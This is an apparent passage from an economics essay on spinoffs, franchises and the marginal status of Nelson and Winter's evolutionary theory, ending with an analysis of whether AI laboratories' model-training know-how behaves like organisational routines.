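Economists use "spinoff" to mean a firm founded by former employees of another firm in the same industry. In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, Klepper (2001) used spinoffs to explain why Detroit came to dominate car making. He traced the background of every firm that entered the American industry between 1895 and 1966. The number of firms peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to 9 by 1941. Detroit had almost no car makers before 1901, but by 1915 firms in the area produced 13 of the 15 leading makes.

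Klepper's explanation is that four of the most successful early firms happened to be near Detroit, and their employees left to found firms nearby, many of which also did well. He measured success by how long a firm made cars and whether it produced a leading make. In his model, better firms are better places to learn, so they have more spinoffs and more capable ones.

The pattern of entry and survival fitted the model, but Klepper had assumed that spinoffs learn from their parents. Good firms might instead employ people who would make good founders anyway. Because the firms in his model choose their research spending and growth to maximise profit, evidence of inheritance between firms is not evidence against dynamic equilibrium theory. *Scaling Production*, a later re-examination of Detroit's rise, objects that Klepper relied mainly on survival. Survival is indeed an incomplete measure, since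 a firm can last for decades while making very few cars.

Studies that follow a particular trait from parent to offspring are better evidence of copying. *Knowledge Inheritance, Vertical Integration And Entrant Survival* examines early car makers that had brought a key activity in-house, and how inherited knowledge of that activity shaped their spinoffs' strategies and performance. In a 2005 study of the American laser industry, Klepper and Sally Sleeper found that spinoffs tended to start with the kinds of laser their parents made.

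In a 2004 study of disk drives, Rajshree Agarwal and co-authors measured a firm's technical know-how by how densely its drives stored data compared with the best available. Spinoffs of more advanced parents were more advanced and more likely to survive. These findings meet the conditions of resemblance and effect on success quite well, but a talented engineer who designed good drives at the parent and then at the spinoff could have produced the same resemblance.

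### Law firms in Silicon Valley

*A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) studied 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley between 1946 and 1996. Of these, 137 had at least one founder who had worked at another local firm in the previous three years. Phillips counted a firm as failed when it disappeared from the annual legal directory or shrank to a single lawyer.

Law firms suit this kind of study because they have clear ranks. Associates are salaried employees, partners own the firm, and name partners are partners whose names appear in the firm's name. Phillips expected senior lawyers to take more of the old firm's routines and resources with them. The failure rates below follow from his estimates.

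| New firm | Compared with | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All founders came from local firms | No founders from local firms | 0.7 times as high |
| Founded by a former name partner | Founded by a former associate | 0.4 times as high |
| Parent firm had recently failed | Parent firm had not | 2.3 times as high |
| Founders came from several local firms | Founders came from one | 2.4 times as high |

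The last result is uncertain because only 19 firms had more than one parent. The advantage of local founders was clear only in a firm's first six years.

Phillips also found that firms founded by name partners were more like their parents than other spinoffs were, both in the number of associates per partner and in the areas of law they covered. The similarity in associates per partner is more interesting, because a tax lawyer will probably practise tax law wherever she works. But she has to decide how to divide work between partners and juniors, and she may well do it the way her old firm did.

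A parent firm's failure rate was about four times as high in the year that one of its lawyers left to found a new firm, even after Phillips accounted for departures in general. The effect faded over time and was larger when the new firm practised in the same areas as its parent. A firm doesn't lose a way of working when another firm copies it. New competition presumably caused some of the damage, but such a large effect suggests that clients and key people had left as well. Phillips had no reliable data on clients and concedes that routines and resources are hard to tell apart.

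### Copying a business on purpose

Some companies grow by reproducing the same business in many places. In a 2001 article, Winter and Gabriel Szulanski argued that such a company first has to find out which features of its original business are worth copying. Because it rarely knows this for certain, it does best to copy a working example closely, even where nobody can say why a detail matters. The chip maker Intel follows this policy in its factories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, it even uses the same wall paint in all of them.

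*Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) tested the argument on an American franchise that sells photocopying, office supplies and business services. *MIT Sloan Management Review* describes the results of an earlier version from 2007, which covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001, of which 111 closed. Headquarters trained owners to sell twelve standard products in set proportions, with the first bringing in 36 per cent of revenue and the twelfth 2 per cent.

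Outlets that departed from this mix were more likely to close. A departure one standard deviation larger doubled the risk, as did a similar increase in the share of revenue from products not on the list. These estimates controlled for outlet size, past growth, changes of ownership and nearby competitors. Fewer than one outlet in twenty closed, so most that departed from the format still survived.

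The evolutionary theory suggests another reason for this result. If firms search for new routines when they perform poorly, a struggling outlet will try new products because it is already in trouble. Accounting for past growth reduces this problem but can't remove it, since an owner may see trouble coming before it affects sales. The researchers also had no data on costs, so some of the outlets that changed the mix may have been more profitable.

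Owners may depart from a format without intending to. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* reports that departures can be a side effect of attempts to pass on knowledge. The franchise study also measured what outlets sold, which is only indirect evidence of how they worked. An outlet could match the sales mix while training its staff in its own way.

Franchises are better evidence of copying between firms than spinoffs are. Franchise owners usually run their own businesses and need not have worked at the original one, so headquarters can pass on a format without sending its best people. Headquarters also provides training and a brand, which make copying much easier than it is for a rival that has to work out the format from outside.

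### Do routines move, or only talented people?

Good firms may attract able people, who then found good firms of their own. If so, spinoffs of successful firms would do well even if their founders copied nothing. This could also explain why spinoffs of failed law firms did badly, since everyone has to leave a firm that closes, including lawyers who would not have been confident enough to leave a thriving one.

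There is some evidence that founders are unusually able. In 2012 Benjamin Campbell and co-authors used linked records of employers and employees in American legal services, and found that high earners were less likely than others to leave their firms, but that those who left were more likely to start new ones. Phillips accounted for founders' age, but age is a poor measure of ability.

Another of his results is harder to explain by talent. Coming from a large firm helped associates and ordinary partners who founded firms, but it slightly hurt name partners. If only ability and contacts mattered, name partners from large firms should have been among the most successful founders. Phillips suggests that they had absorbed routines that didn't suit a small firm. They may also have relied on support staff they no longer had, which would also suggest that their earlier success was partly due to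 their old firms.

Researchers can separate a person's contribution to performance from the firm's by following the same person from one employer to another. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda did this with star stock analysts in 2008. Analysts who changed firms generally performed worse for years afterwards, especially if they moved alone or to a weaker firm. Talent alone can't explain the decline, because the analysts were the same people. Some of what colleagues know how to do together seems to carry over to a new firm, but they have to move together.

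Using linked records, Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov reported in 2012 that Danish manufacturers became more productive after hiring workers from more productive firms. The gain was equivalent to about 0.35 per cent a year for an average firm and remained after the researchers accounted for many characteristics of the workers. This is consistent with workers bringing know-how with them, though the data don't show what they taught their new colleagues.

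Stefan Bender and co-authors combined management scores for German firms with their employees' earnings records. They concluded in 2018 that selecting better workers and paying them more accounted for just under 30 per cent of the link between management practices and productivity. Talent therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the advantage of well-managed firms.

Founders and early staff still matter after a firm opens. In a 2021 study, Joonkyu Choi and co-authors used American records to examine new firms in which a founding team member died prematurely. These firms were smaller, less productive and less likely to survive in later years. If the founding team had fully turned its know-how into routines, losing one person should have done less lasting damage.

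The best way to rule out talent as the explanation is to introduce a practice to a firm without changing its people. The Indian weaving experiment in the previous section did this with consultants. After the Second World War, an American aid programme did it by taking Italian managers to see how American factories worked. Budget cuts excluded some eligible firms. Michela Giorcelli compared these with the firms whose managers were trained, and reported in 2019 that the trained group had higher sales, employment and productivity for at least fifteen years.

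So practices can pass between firms without a transfer of talent, at least when somebody pays for the teaching. The studies of spinoffs don't establish that practices as well as talent pass to a new firm when an employee leaves to found it. To test this, a researcher would need to record a specific practice in both parent and offspring, and compare founders of similar ability who had left for reasons unrelated to that ability, such as a plant closure.

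### How faithful copying has to be

Selection can preserve a good routine only if firms gain from it faster than they lose it. Suppose firms with the routine grow by a factor of $1+b$ each year while the others stay the same size. Each year a fraction $u$ of the firms with the routine lose it, and no other firm adopts it. The routine's share of the industry then settles at

$$\frac{(1+b)(1-u)-1}{b},$$

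or falls to zero if this is negative.

| Firms that lose the routine each year | Final share if it adds 10 points to growth | Final share if it adds 1.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 89% | 40% |
| 2% | 78% | 0% |
| 7% | 23% | 0% |

The treated Indian plants lost about 7 per cent of their new practices a year. The practices had raised productivity by 17 per cent. If a plant that is 10 per cent more productive grows 1 point faster a year, as the section on market selection supposed, that gain would add 1.7 points to annual growth. At those rates the practices would eventually die out, although they were profitable. The figures are rough, but losses would have to be several times lower for the growth of better firms to keep such practices common.

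Errors also accumulate when firms copy from other copies. If each generation of spinoffs keeps 90 per cent of its parent's practices and never recovers the rest, the fifth generation has only 59 per cent of the original firm's practices. A franchise avoids this because every outlet copies the same format from headquarters, which can also correct mistakes.

Useful practices spread and last in many industries despite these losses. The most likely explanation is that managers readopt practices their firms have dropped and copy the ones they think work. That would fit Nelson's view that better practices spread mainly by adoption. It would also mean that cumulative improvement depends heavily on how well managers judge what to copy, and much less on which firms grow.

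## Why did the theory remain marginal in economics?

The theory remained marginal mainly because economists found another way to study the same subject. By the early 1990s they had models in which firms differ, enter markets, innovate and fail, although each firm still makes the best choice it can. Economists preferred those models partly because the evolutionary theory relied on simulations and its central concept, the routine, was vague.

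### Who cites the 1982 book

In a study published in 2018, Geoffrey Hodgson and Juha-Antti Lamberg counted how often academic journals had cited Nelson and Winter's book.

| Citations from | 1983–1989 | 2006–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics journals | 142 | 515 |
| Business and management journals | 82 | 1,766 |

In 1990, business journals caught up with economics journals in how often they cited the book, and they later cited it far more often. Citations in economics also rose, though some of that rise probably reflects the growing number of articles. But the economics journals that cite it most are specialist ones, such as the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics*.

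Hodgson and Lamberg also looked at which works researchers cite together, using 8,474 articles from 1986 to 2010. They found no group of later theoretical works around the book, although one should have formed if theorists had built on it. Instead, the book was linked to separate fields, such as organisational learning and national innovation policy. Hodgson and Lamberg suspect that many authors cite it out of courtesy. Their method can't show how an author used a work, and it leaves out works with few citations, but their finding is still good evidence that no later version of the theory has become widely known.

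Nelson is more hopeful. He thinks many empirical economists hold an evolutionary view without calling it one. When they write for the public, they describe competition in high-tech industries as a contest between innovators, and leading journals publish empirical research with a similar outlook. He may be right about the outlook, but an economist can believe that innovation drives growth without believing that firms satisfice or follow routines.

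### Five partial explanations

Economists value theorems, and Nelson and Winter relied mostly on simulations. The success of evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members often follow simple rules, suggests that this mattered. The firms in Vega-Redondo's model, described in the second section, only imitate and experiment, but he proved a theorem about them, and *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, published his paper in 1997. Theorems alone were not enough, however, since economists paid little attention when Winter, Kaniovski and Dosi proved some about a simplified version of the evolutionary model in 2000.

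Winter puts more weight on the profession's attachment to optimisation. He thinks Friedman's 1953 essay taught economists that they could ignore the details of what happens inside a firm. They do accept behavioural economics, which studies how people depart from rational choice, but he points out that it is overwhelmingly about individuals. His explanation fits economists' neglect of Cyert and March but not their response to research on management. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, another leading journal, published both Bloom and Van Reenen's survey of management practices and the Indian weaving experiment, which found that owners had made costly mistakes for years. Economists seem willing to look inside firms when someone has measured what happens there.

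Disagreement over how to count routines does not seem enough to explain why the theory remained marginal, because economists have kept other concepts that they could not measure properly. From the 1950s, critics in Cambridge, England, asked how anyone could add lathes and lorries into a single quantity of capital. Adding them up requires prices, and those prices depend partly on the rate of profit, which the quantity of capital was supposed to help explain. Winter thinks this dispute should arguably have led economists to abandon the standard theory of growth, but they went on using it. A vague concept probably harms a theory more when a rival theory can explain the same things without it.

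Another explanation is that evolutionary economists split into groups with little in common. Silva (2004), in *On evolutionary technological change and economic growth*, tried to list the assumptions that evolutionary growth theories share, such as firms that differ and an economy out of equilibrium, but found that some models widely accepted as evolutionary didn't fit. She also cites Hodgson, who identified six groups of economists using the word "evolutionary" and four yes-or-no questions on which they could differ, which allow sixteen possible kinds of evolutionary economics. Dollimore and Hodgson (2014), in *Four Essays on Economic Evolution*, warned that the field was in danger of fragmenting and that its general theory had developed little since 1982. Fragmentation helps explain why the theory developed so little, but most of the splitting happened after economists first had the chance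 to take it up.

Explaining the theory's marginal position by the growth of business schools has the same problem. American universities awarded 55,775 graduate degrees in business in 1980 and 170,498 in 2009, while graduate degrees in social sciences and history rose only from 15,406 to 23,474. Hodgson and Lamberg suggest that evolutionary economists moved to business schools for jobs, then built careers in fields such as strategy and science policy and neglected the core theory. But until 1990 most citations to the book came from economics journals, so economists had several years to develop the theory before its audience shifted to other fields. In Italy and Germany, evolutionary economists have kept a stronger position in economics departments, and the theory has not displaced standard economics there either.

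### How optimising firms came to differ

The rival models appeared over about two decades. Boyan Jovanovic published the first of them in 1982, the same year as Nelson and Winter's book, in a paper with both "selection" and "evolution" in its title. In his model, firms differ in efficiency, but a new firm has to learn how efficient it is from its results.

Suppose half of all new firms are efficient. An efficient firm has a good year 70 per cent of the time, and an inefficient one 30 per cent of the time. After a bad first year, a new firm should lower its estimated chance of being efficient from 50 to 30 per cent. After three bad years, the chance is only 7 per cent. The firm may stay open at a loss to learn more, but it will close if its prospects get bad enough. An older firm that has had five more good years than bad ones can be nearly 99 per cent sure that it is efficient, and another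 bad year lowers this only to 97 per cent. Young firms therefore close more often and change size more than old ones, as they do in the real world. The market selects efficient firms in this model, although no firm follows a routine.

Jovanovic's firms eventually learn all they need to know, so entry and exit gradually stop. Hugo Hopenhayn's 1992 model keeps them going by letting each firm's productivity change at random. The bakery in the first section, which made $20\sqrt{x}$ cakes with $x$ hours of labour, did best with 25 hours. If its productivity rises by a fifth, to $24\sqrt{x}$, it grows until it uses 36 hours, which is now the best size. If its productivity falls so far that it can't expect to cover its overheads, it closes, and somebody else pays to open a new bakery. The industry can stay the same size for ever while individual firms grow, shrink and close.

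Productivity doesn't grow over time in Hopenhayn's basic model. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model adds growth, through what Schumpeter called creative destruction: a newcomer invents a better product and takes the market from the firm that made the old one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) sets out a simple version. If a leading firm earns a profit of $\pi$ each year, the interest rate is $r$, and the chance that a newcomer replaces it in any year is $z$, then the firm is worth

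$$v = \frac{(1+r)\,\pi}{r+z}.$$

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a leading firm that earns $10 million a year and can never lose its market is worth $210 million. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced each year, it is worth only $70 million.

The same formula determines how much research newcomers do. Suppose each new product is 20 per cent better than the last and earns 12 million a year. The invention is worth 80 million after allowing for a year's wait before sales begin and the chance that another newcomer will replace its inventor. Newcomers will therefore spend 8 million a year on research for a 10 per cent chance of producing the invention. If research gets cheaper, they do more of it. Leaders then lose their markets sooner, which lowers the value of each invention until research only just covers its cost again. In this example, 10 per cent of products improve by 20 per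 cent each year, so the economy grows by 2 per cent.

Each firm in that model makes a single product. In Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum's 2004 model, as VoxEU (2025) describes it, firms can make several products, and they grow and shrink as they win and lose products through creative destruction. Suppose that each year, for each of its products, a firm has a 10 per cent chance of losing that product and a 9 per cent chance of winning another. Firms of every size then shrink by 1 per cent a year on average, and new firms make up the difference. A firm with one product has about a 9 per cent chance of closing, while a firm with ten products is almost certain to survive. The one-product firms that survive grow by about 9 per cent on average. So the model reproduces the high failure rate of small firms and the fast growth of the survivors without assuming that firms of different sizes behave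 differently.

### What these models gained and left out

Economists could use these models to ask questions that Nelson and Winter's simulations were not built to answer, such as whether an economy does too much or too little research. In the example, an inventor earns 12 million a year, but 10 million of that comes from the firm it replaces, so newcomers may spend more on research than is good for the economy. But later inventors build on the new product without paying for it, so newcomers may also spend too little. Aghion and Howitt could compare the market's growth rate with the best possible one and work out what a research subsidy would do. In Nelson and Winter's simulation, an economist can see what a subsidy does but has no calculated best outcome to compare it with.

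None of the four models explains why some firms are better than others. Jovanovic's firms start out efficient or inefficient, Hopenhayn's become more or less productive at random, and Aghion and Howitt's successful inventors are lucky. Firms also know the odds of making an invention and what it will be worth before anyone has made it. Nelson thinks this leaves out what is most important about innovation, because real inventors are often wrong about what they are making.

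The treatment of know-how is a more serious weakness. In Aghion and Howitt's basic model, a newcomer improves directly on the leader's product without hiring the leader's engineers or learning its methods, even though, as the previous section showed, another firm's way of working can be hard to copy. Leaders in the basic model also do no research because, as Arrow argued, a new product would partly replace their existing profits. The model therefore can't explain industries where established firms make most of the innovations. Later versions give these firms a reason to innovate.

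The timing supports the view that these models displaced the evolutionary theory. Business journals caught up with economics journals in citing Nelson and Winter in 1990, and two of the four models appeared in 1992. But displacement can't explain why economists did so little with Nelson and Winter's growth model in the years after 1974, before any of these models existed. Their preference for theorems and optimisation probably explains that. Without the new models, however, economists with that preference would have had no good account of why firms in the same industry differ and replace one another.

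Evolutionary economists could not easily adopt the new models either. According to Silva, one rule of their research programme forbids theories in which agents optimise. Anyone who followed it could not use the tools that Jovanovic and Hopenhayn were using to study the same facts.

### The 2025 economics prize

In October 2025, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. Half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr for identifying what sustained growth requires, and Aghion and Howitt shared the other half "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

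The prize committee's scientific background paper gives Nelson and Winter little credit. A footnote in its discussion of Aghion and Howitt's predecessors cites the 1982 book as an example of one of the schools of thought that Schumpeter inspired, then says that the paper focuses more narrowly on how creative destruction drives growth in the whole economy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also claims that the question of what drives technological change "was not formally addressed until the early 1990s". But in 1974, Nelson and Winter published a formal model of firms searching for better techniques. The claim is defensible only if "formally" means a model in which firms decide how much research is worth paying for and the whole economy is in equilibrium.

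However, it seems fair to leave Nelson and Winter out of accounts of how Aghion and Howitt developed their model. Aghion and Howitt built on earlier models of firms racing for a patent, and the BBVA Foundation's *Philippe Aghion* quotes Howitt as saying that they adapted models by the French economist Jean Tirole. This is evidence against the idea that evolutionary theory entered the mainstream through Aghion and Howitt's work.

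Much of the evidence in the background paper would support either theory. The committee shows that output per hour grew faster in American industries where more firms closed, which Nelson and Winter would also expect. It also cites Foster and colleagues' figure for the contribution of entry and exit, but random closures would have produced nearly the same figure.

Mokyr's half of the prize is closer to evolutionary thinking. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, people improved their techniques without knowing why they worked, so improvement kept stalling. Growth lasted once science and practical know-how began to improve each other. This resembles Nelson's argument that strong background knowledge helps people search for better techniques. With Ralf Meisenzahl, Mokyr studied 759 British inventors and engineers born before 1830, most of whom improved and installed other people's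 inventions. About two thirds of those who made improvements had been apprentices, which suggests they learned much of their craft by working beside someone who already knew it. In 2008 Mokyr, Hodgson, Knudsen and others published a defence of Darwinian explanations in social science. But Mokyr's work is about whole societies and doesn't show whether firms follow routines.

Economists disagree about how much the laureates explained. Akcigit, in *Creative destruction in economic growth*, argues that their ideas moved innovation from the edge of growth economics to its centre. Conversable Economist, in *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), calls the laureates fully deserving but thinks the committee went too far in saying they had explained innovation-driven growth.

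### Success in management and policy

Management researchers want to know why some firms outperform their rivals for years, so they found Nelson and Winter's theory more useful than economists did. Static theory offers them little help because it assumes that every firm knows the same techniques. The evolutionary theory plausibly attributes lasting success to know-how that other firms find hard to copy. In 1997 David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen added the idea of dynamic capabilities, meaning a firm's ability to change how it works when its market changes.

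The concept of dynamic capabilities is easy to misuse. A researcher can say that a camera company survived the arrival of digital photography because it had dynamic capabilities, and that its rival failed because it lacked them. Unless the researcher measured those capabilities before the outcome was known, the explanation only restates that one firm survived and the other didn't.

Research on how firms learn from one another has stronger evidence behind it. In 1987 Nelson and Winter, with Richard Levin and Alvin Klevorick, reported a survey of about 650 research managers at American companies. In most industries, the managers thought being first to market protected a new product better than a patent did. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the survey in their work on absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use knowledge from outside. They argued that a firm must do some of its own research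 to use other people's discoveries. Economists of all kinds have used both the survey and the idea, so Nelson and Winter's influence on economics in this area went well beyond vocabulary.

Governments took up the related idea of a national innovation system, meaning a country's firms, universities and public agencies and the links between them. In 2001 Sweden named a government agency after innovation systems. The idea gives officials more to consider than the standard argument for subsidising research, which is that inventors receive only part of the benefit. If an invention costs 5 million dollars to develop and is worth 10 million to the country but only 2 million to its inventor, nobody will develop it without help. An official using the idea would also ask whether local firms employ anyone who could use the invention. If they don't, training technicians may do more good than a bigger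 subsidy. This is sensible advice, but its popularity with governments doesn't show that the resulting policies worked.

Outside economics, the theory has mostly supplied a useful vocabulary, along with some solid findings about how firms learn. Nelson would object that this undervalues the vocabulary. He distinguishes formal theory from what he and Winter called appreciative theory, an explanation in words that stays close to the evidence. He believes most of what economists know about the economy is in appreciative theories, and that a broad theory should be judged by the research it guides. The evolutionary theory has done well by that standard, since it led people to survey research managers and write simulations of industry histories. But much of the best evidence on differences between firms came from economists who didn't need the theory. Klepper, for example, traced the founders of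 car companies to test a model in which firms maximise profit.

Winter asks economists to put less of their effort into optimisation, not to abandon it. He says he would gladly debate the subject but doesn't know where to find an opponent. An opponent could fairly ask him for a fact that routines explain and optimisation can't. His best answer might be Henderson's finding that established manufacturers of chip-making equipment got poor results from research on radical redesigns, since incentives alone don't explain those results.

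## Is the know-how of AI laboratories a set of routines?

Some of the know-how of AI laboratories resembles the routines in Nelson and Winter's theory. Laboratories usually build a new model from a design that already worked, and they have settled ways of testing changes to that design. The training recipe for a particular model (its data mixture, code, settings and order of steps) fits the theory less well, because staff deliberately redesign it within months.

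### How a laboratory makes a model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well. Leading companies publish little about how they train their models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method. The fullest accounts come from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

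Staff begin by choosing and filtering text. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 released 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for the first stage of training, 2 trillion for a middle stage that strengthens skills such as mathematics and coding, and 640 billion for teaching the model to handle long documents. Outsiders can see what went in but still have to learn which text helps. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) warns that scientific papers can make a small model worse because their narrow academic style is very different from ordinary writing.

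Staff next do small trial runs, called ablations, in which they change one thing and compare the result with the unchanged version. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* report describes one trial for its 3-billion-weight model, in which a more efficient way of relating each token to earlier ones worked as well as the usual one. The trial used 100 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 11 trillion in the full training. A result like this is easy to write down, but it takes experience to know which ideas are worth testing and which results will hold in a much larger run, since some don't.

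Hugging Face recommends testing every change and adding each successful one to the design before testing the next. Testing ten possible changes in every combination would take 1,024 runs, while testing them one at a time takes about ten. But testing one at a time can miss two changes that help only together, so a laboratory, like Alchian's grasshopper at the top of one rock, can get stuck with a design that no single change improves.

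The main training run can last for months. Staff watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, and have to judge whether a sudden jump will pass or means they should stop. The laboratory has an exact record of the code and settings, but staff can't decide from that record alone. Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens. It also describes a subtle bug in how it split calculations between chips, which spoiled the training. Some of this experience can be turned into code. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that a change to the procedure that adjusts the weights let it train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any such jump.

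In post-training, staff use example answers and rewards for good results to teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. They can write down the examples and the rewards, but the stages of training depend on each other. Ai2 put instructions and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's middle stage to prepare the model for post-training. A team that changed the middle stage alone could disrupt the next team's work, much as the new machine did in Winter's metalworking shop.

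Finally, staff evaluate the model and decide whether to release it. They can publish its test scores, but they need judgement to tell whether a high score reflects general ability or training on similar questions.

In his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the published paper. He works at Hugging Face, so his lecture is not independent support for the company's playbook. Unpublished know-how also isn't necessarily tacit, since a company may log every failed run in detail and keep the log secret. The playbook is evidence that engineers can write down much of what papers leave out.

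### What carries over to the next model

For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Ai2 changed the model's architecture but kept most of Olmo 3's training settings and reused its post-training recipe. It doubled the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its weights) in the middle stage of training because its researchers now understood that setting better. This is persistence with variation, but it is not the inertia Nelson and Winter had in mind, because Ai2 kept the settings mainly to make the two models comparable.

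Copying between companies is better evidence. Alibaba based its first Qwen models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Moonshot based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3, according to Hugging Face. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. Moonshot therefore varied the design it copied, and DeepSeek still had the original, as Hodgson and Knudsen's definition of copying requires. The copy also carries know-how, because other engineers have already found and fixed many of a proven design's faults, and a company that adopts it doesn't have to repeat their work.

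How staff search for improvements probably changes more slowly than any training recipe. A laboratory can replace its data, architecture and settings within a year and still test one change at a time, against the same kind of baseline, with the same people deciding when to stop a training run. Nelson counted such habits of search as routines. But the published accounts describe them only in general terms, and nobody seems to have tracked one through several generations of models at a leading company.

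### Does know-how make better models?

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how far each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning depended on its compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), its release date and its developer. Ten times as much compute would typically raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. So if a developer's models score 69 per cent where others with the same compute score 50, its know-how raises scores as much as a tenfold increase in compute would.

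Differences between developers explained 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in performance. Microsoft appeared to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure is probably too high, because it trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and the calculation excludes the compute that went into those larger models.

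Know-how seems to matter less at the frontier. The top score rose from 30 to 85 per cent between Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025, and extra compute alone would have accounted for the whole rise. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers were not statistically significant. Their compute figures are outsiders' estimates, and the study excludes the reasoning models that have since become the frontier models.

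The calculation may still understate the contribution of know-how, because it takes each company's compute as given. A laboratory that can keep a huge training run going when chips fail can use more compute, and the study counts the resulting gain as an effect of scale.

Mertens and colleagues also found large differences within companies. After allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of these models were specialised for other tasks, but the gap makes it hard to argue that a laboratory's shared habits largely determine how good each model is.

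### Papers, people and secrets

Laboratories spread know-how partly by publishing it. The *Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free manual from Hugging Face, explains how to train a model across many chips at once. It is based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder.

Employees can also take unpublished know-how to a rival. California, where many of the laboratories are based, does not generally enforce agreements that bar employees from joining one. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic after its Llama 4 models disappointed. The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, gives a rough measure of Meta's progress. Llama 4 was about 12 points behind the best model when it came out in April 2025, and Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, was about 6 points behind in April 2026. Meta was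 also spending far more on computing, so the new staff may deserve only part of the credit.

Some employees start their own laboratories. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later it became the first company to overtake GPT-4 on the index. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, released its first two models of this kind in July 2026, and the better one roughly matched the leading score from nine months earlier. Like the founders of spinoffs in other industries, these founders brought talent, reputations and access to investors as well as routines.

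The courts deal mainly with the most visible kind of copying. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. In 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. A log of downloaded files is good evidence in such cases, but it is much harder to prove that an engineer used what she remembered about a failed run.

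### How quickly rivals catch up

If rivals can soon match a leading model, the leader's know-how gives it only a brief advantage. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January.

Edwards and Emberson measured the lag every day and averaged the results. Suppose the best open model on 1 May scores 152, and the leading closed models passed 152 on 1 April. The lag is then one month, and it grows to two by 1 June if nobody releases a better open model. Because the scores are uncertain, they counted an open model as equal to a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

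Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones also vary. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that one leading open model matched a closed one from 3.4 months earlier. But *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so the measured gap is too small.

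Rivals can catch up without learning the leader's routines. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but did not publish the training method. About four months later, DeepSeek released a model that scored higher on Epoch's index. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's release that the approach worked, but had to develop its own training method.

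Extra compute doesn't seem to explain all the catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index about six months after GPT-5's release. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, Moonshot used about a tenth as much training compute. Better published methods or training on leading models' answers could account for this. The four-month lag therefore measures how long a performance lead lasts, not how long a routine takes to spread.

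### The technological regime of frontier AI

Frontier AI has some features of an incumbent-driven industry, but rivals catch up faster than one would expect. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead between GPT-4 and June 2026, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They typically held the lead for about seven weeks, which sounds more like an industry in which newcomers keep displacing the leaders.

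The ranking is also more stable than the number of changes suggests. OpenAI overtook its own model in eight of the 17 changes, so the lead passed between companies only nine times. By the dates in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI held the lead about 86 per cent of the time. Some changes were too small to be meaningful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 by less than a point, when the margin of error on each score was about three points.

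Breschi and colleagues expected established firms to dominate when they can prevent copying and build on their own past work. Frontier laboratories do build on their past models, but they can't keep rivals from matching their results for long. Even so, few companies lead, and the cost of compute may explain why. A newcomer can read the same papers and hire the same engineers but may still be unable to afford the largest training runs. This barrier is not among Breschi and colleagues' four conditions, but it is similar to the one in Sutton's theory, where the biggest spenders on research can take much of the market.

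The gap between American and Chinese models fits this explanation. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, though Chinese companies could also be behind for other reasons.

Small developers have more opportunity below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the compute needed to reach a fairly low test score fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. So AI may have two regimes at once, with a few large companies leading and many more developers finding ways to use less compute to match what the leaders have already achieved.

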